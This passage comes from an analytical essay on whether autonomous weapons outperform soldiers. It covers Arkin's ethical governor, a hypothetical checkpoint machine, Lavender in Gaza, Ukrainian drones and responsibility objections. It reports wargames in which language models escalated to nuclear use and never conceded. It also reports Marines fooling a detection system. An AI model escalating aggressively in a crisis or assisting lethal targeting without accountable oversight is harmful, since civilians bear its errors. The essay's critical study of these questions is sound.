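In 2005 Gordon Johnson, of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, argued for unemotional machines: "They don't care if the guy next to them has just been shot" (quoted in *Warfare*). Arkin's argument has more to do with risk. His *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) proposes that robots, which have no lives to protect, follow a "first-do-no-harm" strategy where soldiers might shoot first and ask questions later.

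This is probably the strongest part of his argument because it doesn't require robots to understand anything, though it does require armies to be willing to lose them. An army with only three robots might set them to fire early, and so might an officer who fears for nearby soldiers. Through that setting, the officer's fear would affect every car the robots met, not just those he met himself.

A machine without emotions would lack the rage that leads to massacres, but it would also lack the emotions that hold soldiers back. Arkin himself cites interviews with 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions even though 80% had the chance. Historians have since challenged these figures, which come from the army historian S. L. A. Marshall. If they are even partly right, many soldiers are very reluctant to kill. The survey of misconduct did not measure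 this reluctance.

Arkin also gives reasons that have little to do with emotion. Robots could have better sensors than people, such as radar that sees through walls, and could combine information from many sources more quickly. They could also watch the soldiers around them and report violations, which would be useful because many troops would not promise to do so. But unarmed cameras can record violations too, so this last reason supports putting recording equipment on the battlefield rather than letting machines decide when to fire.

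### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's proposal for making a machine follow the law is the ethical governor, a software component between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that fires the weapon. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within limits. Before the robot can use lethal force, a human must authorise it, there must be a military need, and someone must accept responsibility. The process then has these steps:

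1. The robot's control software proposes an action, such as firing at a vehicle.
2. The governor turns information from sensors, maps and intelligence into statements such as "the target is near a medical facility". The perception software has also labelled the target, for instance as a combatant, and given a degree of certainty. If this is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, although it can try to get a better look.
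3. The governor compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war and others from the rules of engagement, which are an army's own orders about when to use force. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It checks whether the rules of engagement oblige the robot to attack. If they do not, the robot holds its fire.
5. It estimates the damage that an attack would do. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the firing position that would do the least harm. If the harm would still be too great for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon.
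6. If some option passes, the robot fires. If none does, the governor suppresses the attack and informs the operator which rule was the obstacle.
7. The operator can override a rule by marking it as inactive.

The fourth step makes the robot more restrained than the law requires, because it can attack only when the attack is lawful and it has orders to attack. But once it has orders and no prohibition applies, it cannot choose to hold fire. If its orders covered enemy soldiers in the open, it would shoot the man Orwell chose not to shoot, who was holding up his trousers as he ran.

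For the fifth step, Arkin's team needed a way to decide how much civilian harm was too much. The prototype used a table with invented values:

| Importance of the target | Greatest collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

This makes proportionality easy for a computer to assess, but only because people have already made the hard judgments, such as that a particular tank is a 3 and that the deaths of five bystanders are "medium". The last row is especially doubtful as law because it allows even the highest category of harm if the target is important enough. Under the legal rule, civilian deaths still count however important the target is. A programmer could put better numbers in the table, but lawyers have no agreed formula for choosing them.

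### The car at the checkpoint

Suppose the checkpoint machine has an ethical governor. The car approaches at dusk without slowing, and the control software proposes to fire. The perception software labels the car a bomb with 70% certainty, which is below the 90% threshold, so the machine flashes its warning light and waits. The car keeps coming, and the certainty rises to 92%. No hospital or mosque is nearby, so no prohibition applies, and the machine's orders oblige it to stop car bombs. An explosion might injure people in the bus queue, which the governor counts as medium damage, but a car bomb has an importance of 4, so the machine fires.

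Every step has worked as Arkin intended, but the people in the car may still have been a family. The prohibition on attacking civilians would not have protected a family, because the machine had already classified the people as something else and the governor takes that classification as given. Distinction is easy to write as a rule ("do not fire at civilians") but very hard to apply, because no sensor detects civilians as such. Arkin's team called accurate recognition of targets a major assumption of the research, and Arkin lists it among the "daunting problems" that remain.

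Even the 92% may be misleading. If one car in 1,000 carries a bomb, a machine that recognises 95% of bombers and wrongly flags 6 of every 1,000 harmless cars will be wrong about most of the cars it flags. Out of 100,000 cars, it would flag 95 of the 100 with bombs and about 599 of the 99,900 without, so only about 14% of the 694 flagged cars would carry bombs. If the software did not take into account how rare bombers are, the probability it calculated would be far too high, and the governor would rely on that figure even if its rules were correct.

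The threshold is also a moral choice. Suppose that a bomber who gets through would kill ten people, that a mistaken shot would kill a family of four, and that a shot at a real bomber would harm nobody else. If *p* is the probability that the car has a bomb, then holding fire leads to 10*p* innocent deaths on average, and firing leads to 4(1 − *p*). Firing leads to fewer whenever *p* is above 4/14, or about 29%. A machine that simply minimised innocent deaths would therefore fire at many cars that probably contained families. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, by contrast, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The protocol does not specify how much doubt, so whoever sets the threshold at 90% has to decide.

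### What Arkin's team built and tested

Arkin's team built a prototype of the governor and tested it on a simulated drone. They had the drone's control software propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor suppressed the attack because a rule barred it from firing at targets near cultural landmarks. Most people would probably approve, but the rule was broader than the law behind it, which protects cultural property from attack but not everyone near it. If the mourners were all enemy soldiers, an operator who overrode the governor and attacked them without damaging the cemetery might not have broken the law of war.

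In another test, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor found a place where a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the target was important enough to permit a low level of collateral damage. An operator who stopped the bomb to spare the people in the taxi would have been overriding the governor to hold fire.

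The simulation gave the drone correct identifications and used hypothetical figures for weapons and acceptable damage. The tests therefore show that software can apply simple rules when it already has the facts, but not that a robot could establish those facts on a real battlefield. They also do not show that a robot would do better than a soldier, since no soldiers took part. Arkin does not claim otherwise, and in 2013 he called the work "baby-steps" and said it was far from something an army could use.

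### Overriding the governor

Arkin considered human responsibility from the beginning. The summary of his first technical report on the subject, reproduced in FoAM's *robot ethics*, recommends a mechanism for advising operators about who is ultimately responsible for deploying the robot. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that gives this advice before a mission begins.

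The design makes it easier to hold fire than to fire. The governor can permit an attack only while the robot has authorisation to use lethal force, so a human can stop an attack by withdrawing the authorisation. To fire against the governor's decision, the operator has to deactivate any rule that forbids the attack. Rules for a particular mission are in a short-term store, while those that encode the law of war are in a long-term store, and changing the latter requires "two-key" permission, presumably so that no one can do it alone.

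An operator who went through all this would find it difficult to claim later that he had fired by accident. Each rule comes with a description he can read, so he could know exactly which one he was overriding. Whether he had done anything wrong would still depend on the rule, since overriding the prohibition on attacking hospitals is much worse than overriding an order to stay inside the mission area.

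Arkin holds that a human must always bear responsibility for what these weapons do, because robots are not moral agents. That person could be a scientist, an industrialist, a policymaker, a commander or a soldier. An operator can therefore be responsible for the result whether he overrides the governor or leaves it on, and so can an engineer who set the threshold too low. This does not imply that a court should presume an operator guilty because he overrode the governor.

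### How Arkin's position has developed

In 2008 Arkin told the New York Times that his "research hypothesis" was that robots could behave better than soldiers. In a 2010 article he wrote that he was convinced this was true, but that it was too early to tell whether his own project would succeed. His confidence seems to rest more on what he sees as the weakness of soldiers and the general progress of technology than on anything his prototype did.

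By 2013 he was more specific about where robots might do better. He expected them to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and mainly under "bounded morality", meaning narrow situations where a robot does not need the full range of human moral abilities. He had in mind wars between states, and said using such robots in counterinsurgency was not a short-term goal. A checkpoint where any car might hold a bomber or a family is a typical counterinsurgency problem, so it is close to the worst case for his argument. His main evidence about soldiers also comes from a counterinsurgency, in Iraq. Soldiers may behave better when the enemy wears a uniform and keeps away from civilians. If so, robots would have a harder standard to beat in the wars for which he recommends them.

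*Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2015, is a shorter version of Arkin's 2013 paper. In it, Arkin suggests that if robots can follow the law better than soldiers, there "may even exist a moral imperative" to use them. He compares this to Human Rights Watch's position that armies should use precision-guided weapons in cities. The comparison supports a duty on armies to choose the better weapon, but it has little bearing on a soldier who disagrees with that weapon's assessment of a particular car.

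Arkin has never asked armies to deploy the weapons immediately. In 2013 he supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards, but opposed an outright ban as premature and probably unenforceable. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, still expects robots to become more ethical than soldiers eventually, but says they should work alongside soldiers rather than replace them, so that people do not forget how horrible war is. He would keep the moratorium until someone has shown that the weapons are safe and effective. If they cannot reduce harm to civilians, he thinks they should be illegal.

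## How machines have performed in lethal decisions so far

Nobody has compared Arkin's ethical governor with soldiers at deciding whether to fire on a particular person or vehicle, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for any other machine. The evidence so far comes mostly from Gaza and Ukraine, where armies have used targeting software in combat, and from wargames played by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

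### What a fair test would need

To find out whether its checkpoint machine was better than its guards, an army could start with the ethical Turing test, in which both judge the same recorded cars and the examiners know what was in each one. Combat records would be a poor substitute, because the shot may destroy the evidence. A fair comparison would also need these features:

- The soldiers and the machine have the same information. If only the machine has a thermal camera, it may win because of the camera, which the army could simply give to the soldiers.
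- The examiners count families shot and bombers missed separately. If one car in 1,000 carries a bomb, a machine that never fires is right 99.9% of the time.
- Someone tries to fool both the soldiers and the machine, as a real enemy would.

The test would also have to be large. Suppose again that the average soldier fires on 10 of every 1,000 harmless cars and the machine on 6. If their mistakes are unrelated, the examiners would have to show both about 7,800 harmless cars to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

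The result would depend on the level of certainty required before the machine fires. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, describes hypothetical software that flags only people who match every feature of a fighter. Of the people it flags, 99% are fighters, but it misses half of all fighters. If the army also accepts partial matches, the software will flag more fighters but also more civilians. The same machine could therefore perform better than soldiers at one threshold and worse at another, so the examiners should test it at the threshold the army would use.

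### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed public account of targeting software in use is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call. It describes Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, and relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, could not verify their accounts, and the IDF disputes them.

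According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses, which civilians in a war zone also often do.

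The table compares the officers' account with the IDF's published explanation of the software (IDF, 2024) and its statement to the *Guardian*.

| | The officers' account | The IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that rates people as likely militants | A database that cross-references intelligence |
| People flagged | Up to 37,000 at its peak | It is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
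| Errors | About 10% of those flagged | No rate given, but the tools reduce the risk of errors |
| Human review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target was a man | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| Civilian deaths accepted | Up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant | Commanders assess each strike individually |

Some of this disagreement may arise because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did under pressure to produce more targets. But the two accounts can't both be entirely right, because the officers also say the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind them.

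### What the reported error rate implies

If Lavender wrongly flagged 10% of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake. The 10% comes from a random sample of several hundred flagged people, whom intelligence staff checked by hand about two weeks into the war. If they checked 300 and found 30 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

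The number could also be higher for reasons unrelated to sample size. One officer said the army lowered its threshold for attack on days when it ran short of targets, and that the machine flagged police and civil defence workers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly. A sample from before such a change would not describe the longer list. The number also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A police officer who works for the Hamas government is connected to Hamas, but he is generally a civilian under the law of war unless he also fights.

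We don't know whether Lavender was less accurate than people. Nobody has published an error rate for the analysts who used to investigate each target by hand, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software should flag more civilians by mistake than people do. But the older method produced only a few dozen targets. If analysts had listed 50 people and been wrong about 20%, they would have listed 10 by mistake. Lavender could have had half that error rate and still have put hundreds of times as many people in danger.

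The human check could have corrected few of the list's errors. Officers listened for a male voice, because they assumed that neither group had women in its military wing, so they could catch a mistake only when the person flagged was a woman. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have checked all 37,000 in about 206 hours. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also finds no indication that anyone had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

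One senior officer defended the software much as Arkin might have. He said that everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Arkin hoped that a machine without anger would kill fewer civilians, but if this officer is right about himself, that lack of anger may also make people more willing to approve attacks.

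### From a wrong name to a wrongful attack

Before a person on Lavender's list is attacked, someone still has to find them, estimate who else is nearby, choose a weapon and approve the strike. Some of the people Lavender wrongly flagged presumably survived because nobody found them or because a commander rejected the attack, so the number attacked because of these errors should be lower than the number wrongly flagged.

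But new mistakes can occur after the list is complete. Wolf distinguishes between classifying someone as a fighter and later identifying and locating that person. One officer gave the example of a militant who gave his phone to his son or brother, whom the army would then bomb instead. If the list and the tracking were each right 90% of the time, only 81% of strikes would be aimed at a real militant in the right place.

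Attacks can also kill many civilians even when every identification is correct. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes on people from a list with a 10% error rate, and each strike kills the person targeted and three bystanders. The strikes would kill 100 misidentified people and 3,000 bystanders. A perfect list would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes, but the other 900 would still kill 2,700 bystanders. In this example, the civilian death toll depends much more on how many bystander deaths commanders accept than on the list's accuracy.

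Commanders can limit bystander deaths only if they know who is inside a building. The officers said software often miscounted the people in a house. Just Security describes reports that the IDF divided the territory into 620 sectors, each several city blocks in size, and used a rudimentary statistical model to estimate how many civilians were present. An average for several blocks is a poor guide to the number of people in a particular house, especially when families are fleeing from one area to another.

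### Drones in Ukraine

The best evidence for machines in Ukraine concerns hitting a target that a person has already chosen. In terminal guidance, a pilot marks the target on the drone's camera, and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* cites Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator, as saying that the systems now on the battlefield still have a human in the loop to a considerable extent.

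The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to CSIS, terminal guidance raises the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, so soldiers need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes a smaller gain, "three- or four-fold".

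These figures come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and manufacturers, some of whom sell drones, and not from a controlled test. Still, the gain is large, and the obvious cause is that a drone that can steer itself no longer fails when it loses its signal. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a rough comparison on the same target. Two pilots failed to hit a warehouse near the village of Borysivka because of jamming, and a third then hit it with a self-guiding drone called Bumblebee. It was unclear who was inside and whether the explosion had injured any Russian soldiers.

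In Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's terms, terminal guidance reduces practical mistakes. It does not prevent a pilot's empirical mistakes, and it can make their results worse. If a pilot marks an ambulance because he thinks it is a troop carrier, terminal guidance makes the drone more likely to hit the ambulance.

Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January. It also ran tests that month in which each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. The tests measured whether a drone could find and hit a vehicle, but not whether it would avoid hitting a civilian car.

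The case for machines is also strong when the target has nobody on board. Varenikova (2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November. A similar case applies to Iron Dome and to Phalanx, a gun that defends American warships, because people cannot monitor and react nearly as fast as these systems. Such weapons can still mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, as Patriot batteries did in Iraq in 2003.

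### A drone that chose its own target

On 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent about six small drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, the drones had no radio link to anyone. One of them chose its own target, probably the station's propane tanks, but missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, killing three civilians sheltering nearby.

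*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes an attack that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Investigators found a small commercial Nvidia computer and unencrypted targeting software in the wreckage. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in the case, but the missing antennas and the readable code support their account.

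The deaths involved human choices as well as the machine's. People sent the drone to a petrol station to search for a type of object without knowing who would be nearby. The drone seems to have found such an object and then missed it. A drone with a human pilot might have missed too, and one attack is not enough to establish an error rate. But a pilot who saw people sheltering beside the station could have turned away. This drone was at level 5 of the scale in the first section, so nobody could override it to stop the attack.

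More cases may not bring much better data. Weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds (Small Wars Journal, 2026). At Zaporizhzhia, the code showed what the drone was searching for. To judge its decision fully, investigators would also need to know what its camera recorded in the last few seconds and what else the drone might have hit.

### Language models in war and wargames

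Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) discusses the American-led air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Senior officials credit AI with much of the campaign's speed and scale, while some critics blame over-reliance on it for targeting errors and civilian deaths. Both claims are hard to assess without published error rates for the software and the officers who used it.

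Researchers' experiments are more open, but they mostly ask language models to play national leaders or their advisers. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams drawn from 214 national security experts and to OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and its instructions. These models are now old, so the experiment is more useful as a design than as a guide to current systems.

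In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model ever gave in, even when losing badly. No humans played the same games, so we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules of the game.

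Neither experiment measures whether a model can tell a bomber from a family. Choosing national strategy is a different task from deciding whether to fire on a car, so whether a model escalates or negotiates in a game doesn't show how well it would recognise civilians. The experiments give no evidence that machines are better than people at either task.

### How machine targeting fails

A machine may perform badly when its surroundings differ from its training data. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system in another. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) add in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that no dataset or simulation can capture every aspect of a battlefield. For example, a checkpoint machine that learned to associate metal cylinders with bombs might misidentify the cooking gas cylinders that families in another town carry on their car roofs.

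A system's task can change even if it is used in the same place. Assaad and Dorsey write that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that operators later repurposed it for targeting. A good record of finding trucks in drone footage would not show that it could recommend which trucks to destroy.

Enemies will also try to fool the machine. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre recounts a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a camera system that engineers had spent several days training to detect people. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and another disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. A human guard would probably have noticed a moving cardboard box, although a guard can fall for tricks that would not fool a thermal camera. A fair test should therefore let the opponent try new tricks after seeing how the machine works.

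An enemy soldier stops being a lawful target when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to defend himself, but his uniform stays the same, so a machine that recognises uniforms perfectly could still attack him unlawfully. It would also have to recognise raised hands, a white cloth or a man who can no longer hold his rifle, and distinguish these from a trick. If a soldier drops his weapon after a drone with terminal guidance has locked on to him and jamming has cut its link to the pilot, the pilot may see him surrender but be unable to stop the attack.

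Finally, every copy of a machine can make the same mistake. Suppose that 2 of every 1,000 harmless cars are taxis with a gas tank in the boot, and that the software mistakes all of them for bombs. These taxis would be 2 of the 6 harmless cars per 1,000 that our machine fires on. The machine would still fire on fewer harmless cars than the soldier, who fires on 10 per 1,000, but it would fire on every such taxi at every checkpoint in the country. Soldiers make more varied mistakes, so a taxi driver would have a good chance of meeting a guard who knew about gas tanks.

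Engineers who find a fault in shared software can correct every copy at once, while an army would have to retrain thousands of guards to correct the same mistake. But if each unit sees only one or two mistaken shootings, nobody may notice the pattern unless the army collects and compares the records.

### Where machines have an advantage

The evidence supports quite different conclusions for different tasks:

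| Task | Evidence that machines do better than people |
|---|---|
| Steering a drone to a target that a person chose | Good, though it comes from field reports and interviews |
| Reacting to incoming missiles and drones | Good for speed, mostly where few civilians are at risk |
| Searching large amounts of data for possible fighters | Good for speed, but none for accuracy |
| Distinguishing civilians from fighters who wear no uniform | None |
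| Recognising surrender or serious injury | None |
| Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive | None |

"None" means that no published comparison seems to show an advantage for the machine, not that soldiers have done better. Soldiers may do these things badly, and armies may have unreleased test results. Still, punishing soldiers for overriding a machine requires evidence that it is better at the decision they overrode. For the car at the checkpoint, the evidence might justify letting the machine aim the gun after the soldier has decided to fire, but it does not yet justify telling him to trust the machine about who is in the car.

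## Objections that fewer civilian deaths would not answer

Suppose an army has good evidence that its checkpoint machine fires on 6 of every 1,000 harmless cars, while its soldiers fire on 10. Some people would still object to using the machine. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, though they concede that enough saved lives might outweigh this. Other objections concern who answers for the deaths, whether a machine can kill people without disrespecting them, whether the law requires a human to decide, and how such machines would change war in general.

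*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) puts the burden of proving such objections on the people who want a ban. That seems fair in this case, because if the machine were banned, soldiers would fire on four more harmless cars in every 1,000. But an objection too weak to justify a ban can still be a good reason to let a soldier stop the machine.

### Nobody to hold responsible

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It knows that they are surrendering and attacks anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too costly or because the attack would frighten other enemies. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead. He rejects each candidate:

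- **The programmers** built a machine that learns from experience, so they could not predict or control what it would do.
- **The commander** did not order the crime. We hold officers responsible for their orders, but usually not for what a subordinate does in defiance of them.
- **The machine** cannot be punished unless it can suffer. A machine that could suffer would probably be a full moral agent, and sending it to war would then be no better than sending a soldier.

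Sparrow also assumes that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he says, we "treat our enemy like vermin", and grieving relatives cannot find out who killed their family or why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he rejects a weapon that typically does so, however few people it kills.

The argument works best for a machine with goals of its own, and the checkpoint machine may be much simpler. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow accepts that some weapons then in development probably had no agency and merely carried out their commanders' intentions. If the checkpoint machine is like them, it is natural to hold the officer responsible, at least for posting it.

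Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think that someone would be responsible for the killings of even a nearly autonomous machine. Sparrow had compared such machines to child soldiers, who understand too little to be fully to blame for a killing but perhaps too much for the blame to pass to an adult. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving weapons to someone who is not competent to use them is negligent, just as letting a learner drive alone is.

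This is a good answer to the case of the surrendering soldiers, if the army should have known that the aircraft might do such a thing. It is less helpful in the checkpoint case, where the machine has passed its tests and does better than the guards. Posting the machine there does not look negligent, even though it will still kill some families.

### A tolerable rate of error

Simpson and Müller deal with such deaths by comparing weapons to bridges and drugs. Engineers design a bridge to a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it must reach. If someone drives a 7-ton truck over a bridge with a 5-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and the inspector probably is too. But if the bridge falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have been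 a waste of money.

One bad outcome does not show whether a drug meets its standard. Mefloquine, which protects against malaria, makes some people hallucinate. If the standard allows this in 1 patient in 1,000, regulators have to count cases across many patients. If the drug meets the standard, Simpson and Müller still hold the company responsible for the hallucinations, because it knowingly sells something that can cause serious harm, but they do not think the company is to blame.

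A regulator could treat the checkpoint machine the same way, allowing it to fire on at most 6 of every 1,000 harmless cars. The army would then be responsible for every family the machine killed, and could owe an explanation and compensation, but nobody would necessarily be to blame. If the rate rose to 12 per 1,000, investigators would look for whoever had built, tested or maintained the machine badly. They would need a lot of data, because a machine with the higher rate has about a 31% chance of firing on no more than one of 200 harmless cars. The records of a single quiet checkpoint might therefore not reveal the fault.

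Setting the limit is also difficult. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) points out that even a rifle has no single level of reliability, since it may jam more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest. A regulator might therefore need different limits for different towns, or for day and night.

The machine also differs from a bridge in that people who risk their lives on a bridge usually benefit from it, while drivers at a checkpoint may get nothing from the army guarding it. Simpson and Müller think the crucial issue is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly. If the machine replaces average soldiers, both they and the drivers become safer. But if it replaces the well-trained guards who fire on only 4 harmless cars in 1,000, the drivers' risk rises by half to keep the guards out of danger, which would be hard to justify to the drivers.

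Some writers look for a responsible person instead of a standard. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, finds one in the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest "blank check" responsibility, which a person of high standing would accept in advance for whatever the machines did. This almost exactly meets Sparrow's requirement, which is only that someone accept responsibility or be capable of being held responsible. But punishing a general for a shooting he could neither foresee nor prevent seems more like a formality than justice.

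Blog of the APA argues that spreading responsibility among operators, contractors and others has an advantage, because young soldiers now carry much of the moral burden of war and being culpable is bad for a person. A guard who never has to shoot at a car is spared that burden. But the relatives of the people in the car may object, because the same arrangement makes it harder for them to learn who was at fault.

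### Human mistakes also go unpunished

Heller replies to Sparrow that soldiers leave a responsibility gap too. A soldier has not committed a war crime if he honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank, or if his normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller thinks the gap autonomous weapons leave is a reason to reject them only if it is larger than the one soldiers leave, and he expects it to be smaller because machines will misidentify fewer targets.

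Whether the machine reduces the problem of shootings without a culprit depends on whether we measure their number or their proportion. Suppose that soldiers fire on ten families, once out of hatred and nine times by mistake, and that the machine fires on six, always by mistake. The number of shootings without a culprit falls from nine to six, but the proportion rises from 90% to 100%. Heller cares about the number. Sparrow's principle is about weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, so he could say that the machine has made things worse. At a checkpoint, the number seems more important to me than the proportion, as it would to any driver, because three fewer shootings without a culprit also means three fewer families shot by mistake.

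In a reply to Heller in the same journal, Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, agrees that the gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. The law mainly criminalises intended harm, governments often lack the will to investigate unintended harm, and many people assume that some mistakes are unavoidable. A strike also involves many people, who can blame one another. The analyst who estimates civilian deaths can feel that the commander pushed him towards a low figure, while the commander can say that he relied on the estimate.

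Bo also doubts that human and machine errors can be counted separately. People label the data that a targeting program learns from, and the program's output influences the people who approve attacks. If an engineer labelled farm trucks as military vehicles and an officer approved a strike on one after a quick look at the screen, it makes little sense to ask whether the human or the machine made the mistake. This weakens Heller's comparison, but it mostly shows that armies should investigate everyone involved, including, as Bo expects, the people who failed to supervise the machine. It does not show that the machine would leave a larger gap.

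The responsibility objection supports giving soldiers a veto over the robot's attacks. Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval for each attack would avoid the problem for a while, though he expects the pace of battle to push armies into dropping the requirement. But the veto answers the objection only if soldiers are free to use it. If an army punished guards for stopping the machine but never for letting it fire, most guards would let it fire, and the army could name who approved an attack even though no one had decided to make it.

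A soldier who fires after the machine has refused leaves no responsibility gap, because everybody knows who decided. But that does not give him a right to fire. Sparrow treats responsibility as necessary for a just killing, but it is not sufficient, because a murderer can also be responsible for a killing.

### Respect for the people it kills

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow bases a different objection on the work of the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel thought that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to someone must be "aimed at him as a subject". A soldier can meet this condition if he recognises his enemy as a person and shoots him for a reason that applies to that person, such as the fact that the enemy is fighting. When a machine picks the target, nobody has considered whether this particular person should die. On this view, killing people this way disrespects them even if the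 machine never picks the wrong target.

Sparrow himself raises the reply that killing people with artillery or bombs shows them no more respect than killing them with an autonomous weapon. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably does not know whom it will kill, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If officers who use these weapons can still have the right relationship with the people they kill, so can an officer who switches on an autonomous weapon. Sparrow adds that the comparison may only make people more uneasy about mines. Leveringhaus also concludes that some of the main objections do not show that autonomous weapons differ morally from established ones.

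Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though the dead man does not suffer. Whether an act expresses contempt depends partly on how people in a society understand it. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill, and he takes this as evidence that using them expresses disrespect. He thinks this is enough to justify working towards a ban, although he admits that the case is weaker than critics might like.

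The comparison with mutilating a corpse seems even weaker if the machine saves lives. A ban on mutilation puts nobody in danger, whereas a ban on the checkpoint machine would lead to the deaths of some families. Public attitudes could also change if people came to believe that the machines were safer. *Is There a Right to Use Military Force* (2024) makes a more basic objection to appeals to dignity, calling them "perhaps more rhetorical than substantial" until someone defines the word.

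Sparrow doubts that civilians' preference for a robot guard over a more dangerous soldier can justify using the robot. In Pakistan's tribal areas, people reportedly preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's far more destructive operations. He thinks such consent is coerced, because the civilians did nothing to cause the conflict and can choose only between two threats to their lives.

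He is right that the drivers' preference does not justify the threat. If the army has no business running a checkpoint, it cannot excuse the checkpoint by saying that drivers prefer the machine. But if there is going to be a checkpoint anyway, it would be strange to ignore their preference just because their options are bad. A prisoner who prefers a clean cell to a dirty one has not consented to prison, but his lack of consent is no reason to give him the dirty cell.

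Sparrow also questions whether doing better than soldiers is good enough. An army that deliberately or negligently killed two civilians for every ten fighters could not defend itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. We expect soldiers never to kill civilians in these ways, even though some will. This argument is convincing about murder and carelessness but less convincing about honest mistakes. Even virtuous soldiers would make those, and an officer who posts soldiers at a checkpoint can foresee them just as well as an officer who posts a machine.

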